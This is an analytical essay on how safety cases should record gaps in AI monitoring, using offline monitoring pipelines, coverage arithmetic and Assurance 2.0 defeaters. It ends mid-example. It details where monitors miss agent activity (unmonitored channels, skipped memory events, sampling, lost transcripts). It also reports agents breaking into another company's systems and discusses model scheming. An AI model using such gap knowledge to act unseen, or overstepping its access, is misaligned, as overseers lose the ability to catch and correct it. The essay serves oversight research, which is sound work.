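# Recording gaps in AI monitoring as evidence in safety cases

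## What a safety case is and how monitoring leaves gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear reactors, aircraft and other systems whose failure could kill people, and assessors review them before accepting or rejecting the system. Testing alone would not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that a manufacturer would have to test an airliner for around 115,000 years to show by tests alone that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. So the manufacturer argues from how it designed and checked the aircraft, with test results as one kind of evidence among several.

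AI developers now make similar arguments about their own models. Some publish risk reports, which assess a model's risks less rigorously than a full safety case. These arguments often rely on monitoring, particularly for internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its models for its own work, including training and testing. A monitor is a model or program that reads an AI system's activity and flags what looks harmful. Monitors do not read everything, and nobody has settled what a safety case should include about the activity they don't read.

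### Claim, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about traditional systems such as flight control, but their account of what goes into a safety case also applies to AI. A claim is a statement, usually in ordinary language, about some property of the system. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that justifies a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through smaller claims, to a single top claim about safety.

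Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent write and run software on its internal systems. The top claim might be that the agent will cause no serious damage over the next three months. Two smaller claims could support it: the agent has no access to the most sensitive systems, and staff will discover anything harmful it does elsewhere in time to undo it. As evidence for the second claim, the company offers six weeks of monitoring with no serious findings and a test in which the monitor flagged most of the fake records of harmful behavior that staff had written.

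Bloomfield and Rushby point out that evidence of this kind normally needs two steps, one from the evidence to a claim about something measured and another from that claim to a claim about something useful. Here the measured claim is that the monitor flagged nothing serious in what it read, and the useful claim is that the agent did nothing serious. The second claim can be false even if the first is true, because the agent may have done something serious that the monitor never read, or that it read and misjudged.

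Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain in a safety case, but they ask the writer to have identified the doubts and to be confident that none of those remaining would change the decision. A recorded doubt is called a "defeater".

### One action on its way through the pipeline

If the coding agent deletes a directory of old files from a shared server, most companies that monitor their internal agents would review the deletion only afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the basic steps of this offline monitoring. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They pieced it together largely from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published, and they note that any particular developer may work differently.

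The software around the agent first has to write the agent's instructions, its reasoning, the delete command and the server's reply into a transcript. If the machine resets, or someone ends the run early, part of the transcript may never reach storage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and runs ended early.

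Next, a monitor should read the transcript, but it may not, either because the company exempted this kind of traffic or because the deletion falls outside the sample that the monitor checks. The monitor may also see only part of the transcript. In one design that Carlucci and colleagues describe, it reads the agent's output without the prompt that led to it, so it could not tell whether an employee had asked for the deletion. Even a monitor that reads everything may wrongly judge the deletion harmless.

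If the monitor flags the deletion, the case goes to a filter, because monitors flag far more cases than people have time to read. In the composite pipeline, the filter discards the large majority of flagged cases and summarizes the rest, and only tens of cases a week reach a person. GovAI complains that outsiders cannot see what happens at this stage. Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag test transcripts of harmful behavior, but not how many of those transcripts reach human review. A filter could discard the deletion, and it would still count as a success for the monitor in the published figure.

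A reviewer then examines the case and closes or escalates it. The reviewer can misjudge the case or rely on a summary that omits a crucial detail. Review can also come late. Where developers give a figure, it happens around 30 minutes after the interaction ends, and some agents work on one task for hours or a whole day.

Last, someone has to respond, by restoring the files, patching a security hole or changing how the company trains the model. Offline monitoring could not have stopped the deletion, but it could have shortened the time before somebody noticed. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic has said it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations, which are part of this last step, catch a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its makers' intentions.

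An action can be missed at any of these points. A coverage gap is activity that no monitor read, for whatever reason, so only losses in recording and reading create one. When a filter or a reviewer drops a case, a monitor has already read it.

### Four kinds of coverage gap

The simplest kind of gap is an unmonitored channel, as when a shop has a camera over the front door but none over the loading dock. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a reviewer into Anthropic in March 2026, the company's internal monitoring did not cover agent traffic outside Claude Code, its coding tool. It also did not cover any calls to subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Charnock and colleagues use both findings as evidence that coverage gaps occur in practice.

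A monitor can cover a channel but skip some of its inputs. This kind of gap is harder to notice than an unmonitored channel, because the channel does have a monitor. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for part of 2026, OpenAI's monitor skipped the events in which an agent condenses its memory to make room for more work.

Actions also go unchecked when a monitor reads only a sample of them. Developers knowingly accept this gap because strong monitors are expensive to run. In one arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the monitor samples different categories of traffic at different rates, with the highest rates where the risk is highest.

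Finally, the record may be missing or unreliable. The shop's camera was running, but an hour of footage is blank, or its clock was wrong, so the footage does not match the till receipts. An unreliable record can weaken a safety case more than a missing one, because the developer counts the agent's activity as monitored even though the monitor read an inaccurate record of it.

Unmonitored channels and skipped inputs are structural gaps. They result from how engineers built the system, so they cover the same activity every time, while a sampling gap covers different activity each day. This difference affects what a developer can infer. If a monitor reads a random tenth of an agent's actions and the agent does something harmful 20 times, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of those actions is about 88%. If the same 20 actions happen in a channel that no monitor reads, the chance is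 zero, however long monitoring continues.

Lost records are an unplanned gap in monitoring, but they are not a random sample of runs. Resets and early terminations probably affect some runs more than others, and a run that ended abnormally may well be one in which the agent was doing something unusual. A developer who treats lost transcripts as unsampled ones assumes that the losses are unrelated to the agent's behavior.

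Charnock and colleagues also mention a fault that is easy to confuse with a coverage gap. The rules that sort traffic may send high-risk activity to a cheaper, weaker monitor. The activity is still monitored, so this isn't strictly a coverage gap, but the weaker monitor is less likely to catch anything.

### Coverage, eligible traffic and catch rate

The US standards institute NIST (2026) described shared terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems as still nascent, so readers need definitions of the terms to make much sense of the percentages.

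Coverage is the share of a stated body of activity that a monitor actually reads, so it can change when the team redefines that activity, even if the monitor stays the same. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) shows this in a small demonstration with an agent that handles payments. The agent takes three actions that count as risky, and the monitor scores one of them. Coverage is one third, and the software lists the two unread actions, a transfer and the deletion of a record. If the team then decides that only actions that change something count as risky, coverage on the same log falls to zero, because the action the monitor scored changed nothing.

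Monitoring also leaves gaps at full scale. OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, which Carlucci and colleagues describe as roughly 99.9% coverage of internal coding traffic. As Charnock and colleagues observe, high coverage of one category can coexist with large gaps elsewhere, and the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests behind the Hugging Face incident.

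Eligible traffic is the activity that a monitoring system is designed to read, whether or not it does. The eligible share can therefore be higher than coverage, the share that the monitor actually reads. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that found such a difference. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's monitoring with access to its internal code and the monitor's configuration. One of their main aims was to estimate the fraction of agent activity that the monitor covered. Constantin reports that 99.2% of traffic from internal agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible, but that the skipped memory events left about 10% of that eligible traffic unread from May to July. If both figures hold for the same weeks,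 the monitor read about 89% of Codex traffic, ten points less than the eligible share. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the exercise and fixed it while the exercise was under way. For all agent traffic from the company's strongest models, Constantin reports a lower and much less certain eligible share, between 75% and 94%.

Catch rate, unlike coverage, is the share of harmful activity a monitor flags out of the harmful activity it reads. OpenAI and Anthropic estimate it with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts staff write to contain the kind of thing a misaligned model might do. Giving these transcripts directly to the monitor doesn't test coverage, because in real use they might never have reached it. Coverage doesn't measure catch rate either. In the payments demonstration, a scored action shows only that the log records a score for it, not what the monitor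 saw or whether it judged correctly.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, accordingly keep the two apart in their proposal for evaluators who would work inside AI companies. They would have those evaluators test one claim that monitors run across all internal deployment contexts, and a separate claim that the monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. Both have to hold. A monitor that reads 90% of activity and catches 80% of the harm in it will flag 72% of all harm, and even that assumes harmful actions are no more common in the unread tenth than anywhere else. Filters and reviewers then reduce the figure further.

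### What "we found nothing serious" leaves out

The safety case for the company's coding agent might include the sentence "we monitored the agent for six weeks and found nothing serious". A reader could not tell from this whether the monitor read nearly all of the agent's activity or a twentieth of it, or whether the unread part was a random selection of routine edits or the whole of one channel. The company must therefore also describe the activity it did not monitor.

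One option is for a safety case to record every known monitoring gap and weigh each against the claim. This is closest to Bloomfield and Rushby's demand that the writer identify the doubts. GovAI makes a similar but more modest request, that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

Another answer is to record only material gaps, those that could change the conclusion. Evaluators already apply a similar test to the text they remove before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the evaluators redacted nothing from the participating companies that was important to their conclusions.

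A third position concerns who can read the record. In the composite pipeline of Carlucci and colleagues, the developer knows that its monitoring has structural gaps, treats their existence and details as sensitive, and keeps them from the monitored model. On this view, the company may well record everything, but the public should not see the details. This is compatible with either of the other two positions, since a company could give its assessors the full list of gaps and publish only the share of activity that went unread.

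## How safety-case methods treat a known gap

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method assumes near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so an AI developer will find doubts harder to resolve than an aircraft maker would. The method's procedure for recording doubts is easier to adopt, because it has definite rules for how a recorded doubt affects an argument.

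The requirement that no remaining doubt could change the decision is called indefeasibility, a term from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Under this requirement, the consequences of a coverage gap matter more than its size. An unmonitored channel with 1% of an agent's traffic could invalidate a safety case if the agent uses it to change live systems, while one with 30% might not matter if it carries only spelling corrections.

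Bloomfield and Rushby test for indefeasibility by checking whether the argument is logically sound, estimating how probable its claims are, searching for defeaters, and assessing the risk from any remaining doubts.

### Soundness before probability

In a sound safety case, the smaller claims must guarantee the larger one, and there must be good reason to believe each piece of evidence and each step. Bloomfield and Rushby reject any step where the smaller claims only "strongly suggest" the larger one. They argue that such a step is either a fallacy or omits a necessary claim. Often the missing claim is what they call a side-claim, a statement that the list of smaller claims is complete.

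Suppose the company with the coding agent claims that staff would notice harmful actions by internal agents within a day. It supports this with two smaller claims, that staff would notice harm done through the code editor and that they would notice harm done through the command line. These prove the larger claim only if a side-claim is also true, that the agent has no other way to act. If the agent can also use an unmonitored database tool, the side-claim is false. The company could add a claim about the database tool, but it would have no evidence for it. This would still improve the safety case, because readers could see which claim lacks evidence.

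Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed. One of the measures they recommend comes from the statistician I. J. Good. For a claim $C$ and evidence $E$, it is

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose the claim is that the agent did nothing harmful through the database tool this month, and the evidence is that the monitor raised no alert. The monitor doesn't read that tool, so the lack of an alert is just as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm, the weight of the evidence, is zero for that channel. The staff may still be 95% confident in the agent, but they were already that confident before they started monitoring.

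In a story from the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favor armoring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armoring the engines instead, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted. A monitor's alert log has the same defect, since a safe channel and one the monitor doesn't read both show zero alerts.

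More of the same evidence would not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After six quiet weeks in two channels, a seventh would not be surprising. The company would learn more by checking the database's own change log.

### What a written doubt does to a case

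Anyone who builds or reviews an Assurance 2.0 case can attach a doubt to any claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats the doubted claim, and every claim that depends on it up to the top of the case, as unsupported until somebody investigates the doubt. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the claim counts as supported again. If the doubt turns out to be right, the claim usually stays unsupported rather than becoming false, because a good objection to a claim need not disprove it. The developer then has to change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual doubt, which is one that somebody has examined but not fully answered.

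An accepted residual doubt no longer blocks the case. An unmonitored channel can therefore block a case until someone investigates it and the remaining doubt is accepted. Investigation matters because, before anyone looks, the database tool might reach only disposable test data or it might reach every customer record. Finding the first would not change the decision to deploy, but finding the second would reverse it. Indefeasibility rules out a doubt that could still reverse the decision.

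The rules are much weaker against a gap that nobody enters. Indefeasibility forbids overlooked doubts, but only a person can find them, and the software that supports Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater to it. If a company knows about the database tool and leaves it out, its case will pass every automatic check, while the case of a company that enters the gap but runs out of time to investigate it will not.

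Eliminative argumentation is one way to make omission harder. The author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon in 1620 and credit its use in safety work to Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein. They also mention a successful application to real systems by Millet and colleagues, who studied the machine protection system of CERN's particle collider.

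For the monitoring claim, the company would list the ways a harmful action could go unnoticed for a day, then try to eliminate them one at a time. For example, there may be no monitor reading the channel, the action may fall outside the sample, the transcript may never reach storage, or a reviewer may read it more than a day later. Coverage gaps appear on such a list from the start, whereas in a positive argument they might appear only in a section on limitations. But the list still has to be complete, so the side-claim problem returns.

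### The same gap as three kinds of doubt

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is wrong, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for the claim, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

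The company could enter its unmonitored database tool as any of these, depending on what it knows and what the case already contains:

| Kind of doubt | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim is wrong | In May an agent deleted records through the database tool, and staff noticed after nine days. |
| Undermining: the evidence is wrong | The case cites six weeks in which the monitor read all agent activity, but it never read the database tool. |
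| Undercutting: the inference may fail | The monitor found nothing harmful in the two channels it read, which says nothing about the third. |

A gap alone rarely rebuts a safety claim, because it shows only that harm could have gone unnoticed. A rebuttal needs an incident or a failed drill. Most coverage gaps will enter as undermining doubts, which are about the evidence, or undercutting doubts, which are about whether the claim follows from it. The choice affects what counts as an answer. A company that records the gap only as an error in its evidence can correct "all agent activity" to "activity in two channels" and close the entry, even though the claim still doesn't follow from the corrected evidence. Recording the gap as an undercutting doubt is therefore usually safer, even when the company also has to correct a figure.

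### Four fates of one defeater

Suppose the company writes: "No monitor reads the agent's calls to the database tool, so a harmful action there could go unnoticed for more than a day."

The company may be able to refute this doubt. Perhaps a database administrator reviews every change each evening, using a log that the agent cannot edit. The channel would still be unmonitored, but staff would notice harm there another way, and the company could support this with a drill in which the administrator found planted changes the same day. A critic can then attach a second defeater to the refutation, because the evening review covers only changes, and an agent could also do harm by reading customer records it should not access. Unless the company answers that too, it has refuted only part of the original doubt.

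The company could also fix the system by extending the monitor to the database tool. The defeater was right, so the company keeps it in the case, marks it as addressed and notes what was wrong and what changed. Bloomfield and colleagues want this history kept for later developers and assessors. The six quiet weeks from before the fix still cover only two channels, so the company needs new evidence for the third.

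Narrowing the claim takes less work. The evidence can support the claim that "harmful actions through the code editor and the command line would be noticed within a day". But the company wanted to use the original claim to show that the agent would cause no serious damage at all, and the narrower one is not enough to show this. The doubt now applies to the claim about serious damage, and narrowing answers it only if something else deals with the database tool, for example if the company removes the agent's access to it.

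Finally, the company can accept the gap as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby require it to consider how likely it is to be wrong in treating the doubt as minor, together with the worst that could follow, and to show that this risk is below a threshold. The entry might read:

> No monitor covers the database tool. The tool reaches only a test copy of the data, which staff restore every night. Engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tool can reach live data, and a loss of $2 million if it does. The head of security accepts this risk until the tool's permissions change.

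That is an expected loss of $2,000. If the company's threshold for the whole case is $50,000, it can accept this gap and ten more like it, but not a hundred. Bloomfield and Rushby separate single doubts that are too serious to accept from minor ones that may add up, and they require the developer to manage the total. If the tool had reached live customer records, the company could not have called the doubt residual.

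The 1 in 1,000 figure is the weak part of such an entry. Weeks without an alert cannot support it because the monitor doesn't read the channel, so the figure has to come from an inspection of the tool's permissions or from somebody's judgment. Barrett and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem. Their example includes the claim that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day, and the defeater is that attacks have gone undetected for many weeks. They assume for the sake of argument that only a minor doubt about timing remains, but they cannot convincingly assess its risk because nobody knows what a novel attack would do. They add that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to include a method for assessing such risks, and they suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm that nobody foresaw. A company with an unmonitored channel can often assess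 its risk more easily, because it can find out what the channel connects to.

### Putting a number on confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby described two simple ways to combine confidence in the parts of a case into confidence in the whole. One multiplies the confidence levels of the parts. The other is more cautious and adds up the doubts (a part with 90% confidence has 10% doubt), then subtracts the total from 100%.

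Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small piece of their cyber argument. This piece claims that a developer could detect a novel attack and take its AI offline within seven days: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. They gave its seven elements made-up confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives about 17% for the whole piece, and the cautious method gives a negative number, which they round up to zero. For the whole piece to reach 95%, each element would need about 99.3%. That would be very hard to justify for an element such as whether executives would shut down a system that makes money.

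These figures shouldn't carry much weight. They assume that the elements are independent and that the argument needs every one of them. In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby say they no longer recommend either method for general use, having developed more precise ones that account for how the parts support the claim. Even before that, they thought the absolute numbers meant little and intended them mainly for comparing versions of an argument. Practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 19 practitioners in which 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

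Under the older methods, deleting any uncertain part of the argument raises the final number, which matters for coverage gaps. A company that leaves the database tool out of its case would score higher than one that includes it with an honest estimate of 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the shortened argument would no longer be deductive, so it should fail the soundness check before anyone calculates a score. This is a good reason to check soundness first, but the check again depends on someone noticing what is missing.

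A company with a long list of gaps may get more use from Barrett and colleagues' separate proposal for choosing which doubts to investigate first. They would start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that could force large changes, and rank the rest by a score. To calculate it, they add the probability that the doubt is right to the gain in confidence from refuting it, and divide the sum by the effort of investigating. In their example, the doubt about slow detection scores 1.38 and a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown protocol scores 0.85. The gains are so small next to the probabilities (0.08 against 0.75 for slow detection) that they hardly affect the ranking. Barrett and colleagues advise testing how much the result depends on the weights.

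### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Six reviewers have since applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument that DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent trial of the method.

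DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. Its tests indicated that the model did not have these abilities. DeepMind set the bar for stealth this high because it reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that a model under comparable oversight would have to be just as skilled.

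The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately, to avoid influencing one another, and then checked its scope and logic. DeepMind had not published a description of the whole deployed system, so the reviewers made their own, with eleven components that included monitors, logging and human reviewers. They worked out ways the system could cause severe harm. Two of them checked every step of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticizing the other's work. The team also weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not establish its conclusion.

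One of the 20 defeaters on their list is that DeepMind assumed its oversight would work and gave no operational evidence that it would. This left open whether monitors have blind spots, whether reviewers get tired or approve things too late, and whether several layers of protection could fail together. Another objection, made in a counter-case, is that DeepMind did not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. The reviewers also cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anybody hiding anything.

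In their first reading, the reviewers also noted that a model doesn't need stealth where there is no effective monitoring, but they never had time to develop this doubt. It may be the most important one they raised about coverage gaps. If DeepMind's agents had an unmonitored channel, a test showing that the model is bad at hiding would provide little evidence about what it could do there. An argument about the model's abilities would then depend on a fact about coverage that is missing from the case.

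DeepMind had already noted 10 of the 20 defeaters. It called its doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the doubts as residual, and objected that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the top claim therefore remains unsupported. A developer that only publishes a list of its monitoring gaps would also leave its top claim unsupported.

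The review may be hard on DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had supported a real decision to deploy the model or was only research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They had little contact with the company. They praise the case as unusually explicit and consider its shortcomings typical of the field.

They recommend that developers state which decision a case supports, describe the deployed system and its surroundings, and specify what changes would invalidate the case. For each unresolved defeater, they want an estimate of the risk and a reason for accepting it. Where a case depends on monitoring or human review, they ask for sample logs, monitor outputs, examples of failures or near misses, and evidence that the controls were applied in the setting the case covers, which is in effect a request for coverage figures. They ask developers who must withhold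 material for security to disclose that it exists and what part it plays in the argument, and to show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

### The paperwork objection

Some critics doubt that safety cases make anything safer. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft, XV230, was lost in Afghanistan, although the Nimrod had a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", and that proper care over it would have saved the aircraft.

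Hawkins finds much the same complaints in the work of Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, which is confirmation bias. They often write the case after the engineers have finished, when it can no longer influence the design, and they treat the document as the goal. All of this could happen with monitoring. A company that wants to show its monitor works will count the weeks without alerts before it counts the channels the monitor doesn't read. If it lists those channels only after deployment, the list may add to the document without changing how the system is monitored.

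Hawkins replies that the remedy is a better process, without new notations. At each level of the argument, the developer should pause to look for significant challenges. The developer can then rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, justify confidence in the disputed material, show that people will operate the system as the argument assumes, or set up monitoring for signs that the challenge is coming true.

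He works through a simplified case for an insulin pump. It lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards, but a report from earlier use describes allergic reactions to the pump's materials. The developer adds them to the list. The omission also casts doubt on how the developer compiled the list, so the case now needs an argument that the process was thorough and a way for users to report new hazards. A company that discovers an unmonitored channel should likewise extend the monitor and ask why its inventory of channels missed this one.

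Hawkins wants developers to search for challenges themselves throughout the work, with independent review later. Barrett and colleagues (2025) trust developers less. They compare a safety case to a trial, in which a defense lawyer may argue one side because a prosecutor argues the other, and they recommend outside critics whose explicit goal is to find flaws. They cite a missile defense system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. The DeepMind review partly supports both sides, since the company had found half of the defeaters and missed the rest.

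Recording doubts therefore partly answers the charge of confirmation bias, particularly when outsiders can add to the record. It does less to prevent safety cases from becoming paperwork, because listing doubts can become a formality too. There is also little evidence that recording doubts helps. Hawkins's pump is only an illustration, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that the best ways to raise and manage defeaters need further evaluation.

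The Nimrod case also counts against putting every gap into the main argument. Hawkins warns that authors who include material "just in case" obscure the part about risk, and advises them to look for challenges that could really threaten the case rather than many trivial ones. A company that lists 400 harmless gaps beside one dangerous one has disclosed the dangerous one, but in a way that makes it easy to miss. It would do better to assess every gap, keep the full list in a separate record, and bring into the argument only the gaps that bear on a claim.

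## How an unmonitored share changes what can be claimed

Whether a gap affects a claim depends partly on arithmetic. The company with the coding agent may want to claim that staff would notice a harmful action, or that harmful actions are rare. The same unread traffic can invalidate one of these claims and barely affect the other.

### The chance that somebody notices

Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to check whether a developer's monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behavior, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. A person sees a harmful action only if all of this works, so the chance is a product:

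$$P(\text{noticed}) = c \times s \times r$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $s$ is the catch rate and $r$ is the chance that a flag on a harmful action reaches a reviewer. With 90% coverage, an 80% catch rate and a 90% chance of review, a reviewer would see about 65% of harmful actions.

The multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as the company measures each factor on the harmful actions that reach that step. That is hard to do. A filter that passes 5% of all flags to reviewers might pass nearly every true alarm or hardly any. The first factor should be the share of harmful actions that a monitor reads, but coverage is the share of all actions that it reads. Diagnostic coverage in industrial safety, by contrast, counts only dangerous faults. Using coverage in the formula assumes that harm is as common in unread activity as in read activity.

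If half of all harmful actions fall in the unread tenth, the first factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the chance of noticing falls from 65% to 36%. If all of them do, the chance is zero, and neither a better monitor nor more reviewers would raise it.

Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free from an infection. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions behind the simplest calculations: the test is perfect, every animal is equally likely to be infected, and every animal is equally likely to be tested. They consider these assumptions usually invalid, but note that uneven risk can help, because a country can test more animals where infection is more likely.

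Suppose a tenth of an AI agent's actions change live systems, and these account for 60% of the harm. If the company running the agent can read only 10% of actions, sampling everything at the same rate would cover 10% of the harm, while reading only the live changes would cover 60%. But the second plan turns the remaining 90% of actions into a structural gap. It also leaves the company unable to check the 60% figure, which was presumably an estimate. Reading a small random sample of the other actions would fix this with little extra reading.

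### Assuming nothing about the unread part

What could the company say about the overall rate of harm if it made no assumption about the actions it didn't read? The economist Charles Manski worked out the answer in 1989 for surveys in which some people's answers are missing. His later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), gives a short derivation. Let $p$ be the harm rate in covered traffic and $q$ the harm rate in unread traffic. The overall rate is

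$$h = cp + (1-c)q$$

A perfect monitor would reveal $c$ and $p$ but nothing about $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

$$cp \;\le\; h \;\le\; cp + (1-c)$$

The upper and lower bounds on the overall rate of harm differ by $1-c$, the unread share. If the monitor reads 90% of actions and finds harm in one of every 10,000 it reads, the overall rate is between 0.009% and 10.009%.

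Monitoring for longer doesn't narrow this range, because every extra week adds unread actions as well as read ones. Econometricians call this an identification problem, as opposed to statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The range can be very wide. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply the formula to polling from May 2024 in which fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded. Donald Trump had the support of 54.4% of respondents. With no assumption about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. To report 54.4% for the whole electorate, a pollster has to assume that nonrespondents have the same preferences as respondents.

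William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case approach in 1954 and later wrote that the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski prefers to report the wide range and then show how each added assumption changes it. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Cochran has a point, since an upper bound of 10% won't help a head of security decide whether to deploy an agent. But if the safety case gives a figure of 0.01% and the upper bound is 10%, nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about traffic that nobody read, and the head of security should want to know what those assumptions are.

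A company could reply that its unread traffic resembles the traffic it reads. The statistician Donald Rubin has argued that it becomes more reasonable to assume missing data resemble observed data as the analyst accounts for more background facts. The company might therefore compare read and unread actions by the same team, on the same kind of task, at the same time of day. Dominitz and Manski answer that Rubin's claim has no general justification, and that accounting for more background facts can even make the assumption false where it was true before. When the gap is structural, the company can't make this comparison at all, because it has no monitored actions in the database tool to show whether the agent behaves differently there.

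Both camps accept the assumption when a well-understood random process determines which data are missing. Random sampling is such a process, so a company can infer much more about a sampling gap than about a structural one.

### When the monitor finds nothing

In the usual case the monitor has found no harm at all, which doesn't prove that the rate is zero. Surgeons have the same difficulty with new operations. If the true rate of some event is $h$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-h)^n$. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

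$$(1-h)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) credits the rule to Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* He applies it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

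*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a software gate that lets an AI agent act unattended once people have approved ten of its actions in a row. At 95% confidence, ten clean approvals rule out only failure rates above 25.9%. That figure is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the chance that the next action will fail. Somebody who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would put that chance at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The bound is high because ten trials are too few. An agent with a 25% failure rate would still pass all of them about 6% of the time. To rule out a rate above 5%, the gate would need 59 clean actions in a row, and for 0.5% it would need 598.

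The bound also depends on what is counted as $n$. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports a rule that an agent never broke in 456 runs. Dividing 3 by 456 gives a bound of about 0.66%. But the runs came from only 114 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the paper uses 114 as its $n$ and gets 2.6%. The bound also applies only to what the checker looks for. Another rule required the agent to check usage before refueling. The checker found no violation in 181 runs, but in one of them the agent checked usage and then refueled even though the reading indicated that it shouldn't.

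A company with 100 channels should also be careful about setting a separate 95% bound for each, because five of the bounds could be wrong.

The gate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* counts only actions that a person approved. If reviewers were stopping the bad ones, a clean record reflects the reviewers' performance more than the agent's. It bounds the failure rate with review, but the operator needs the rate without review, which can't be established from the gate's own records. The same objection applies to a company that uses a clean record from monitored channels as evidence that an unmonitored one is safe.

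### A million actions

Suppose the coding agent takes a million actions in a month, and the monitor never makes a mistake about an action it reads. The company is choosing between two ways to use the monitor.

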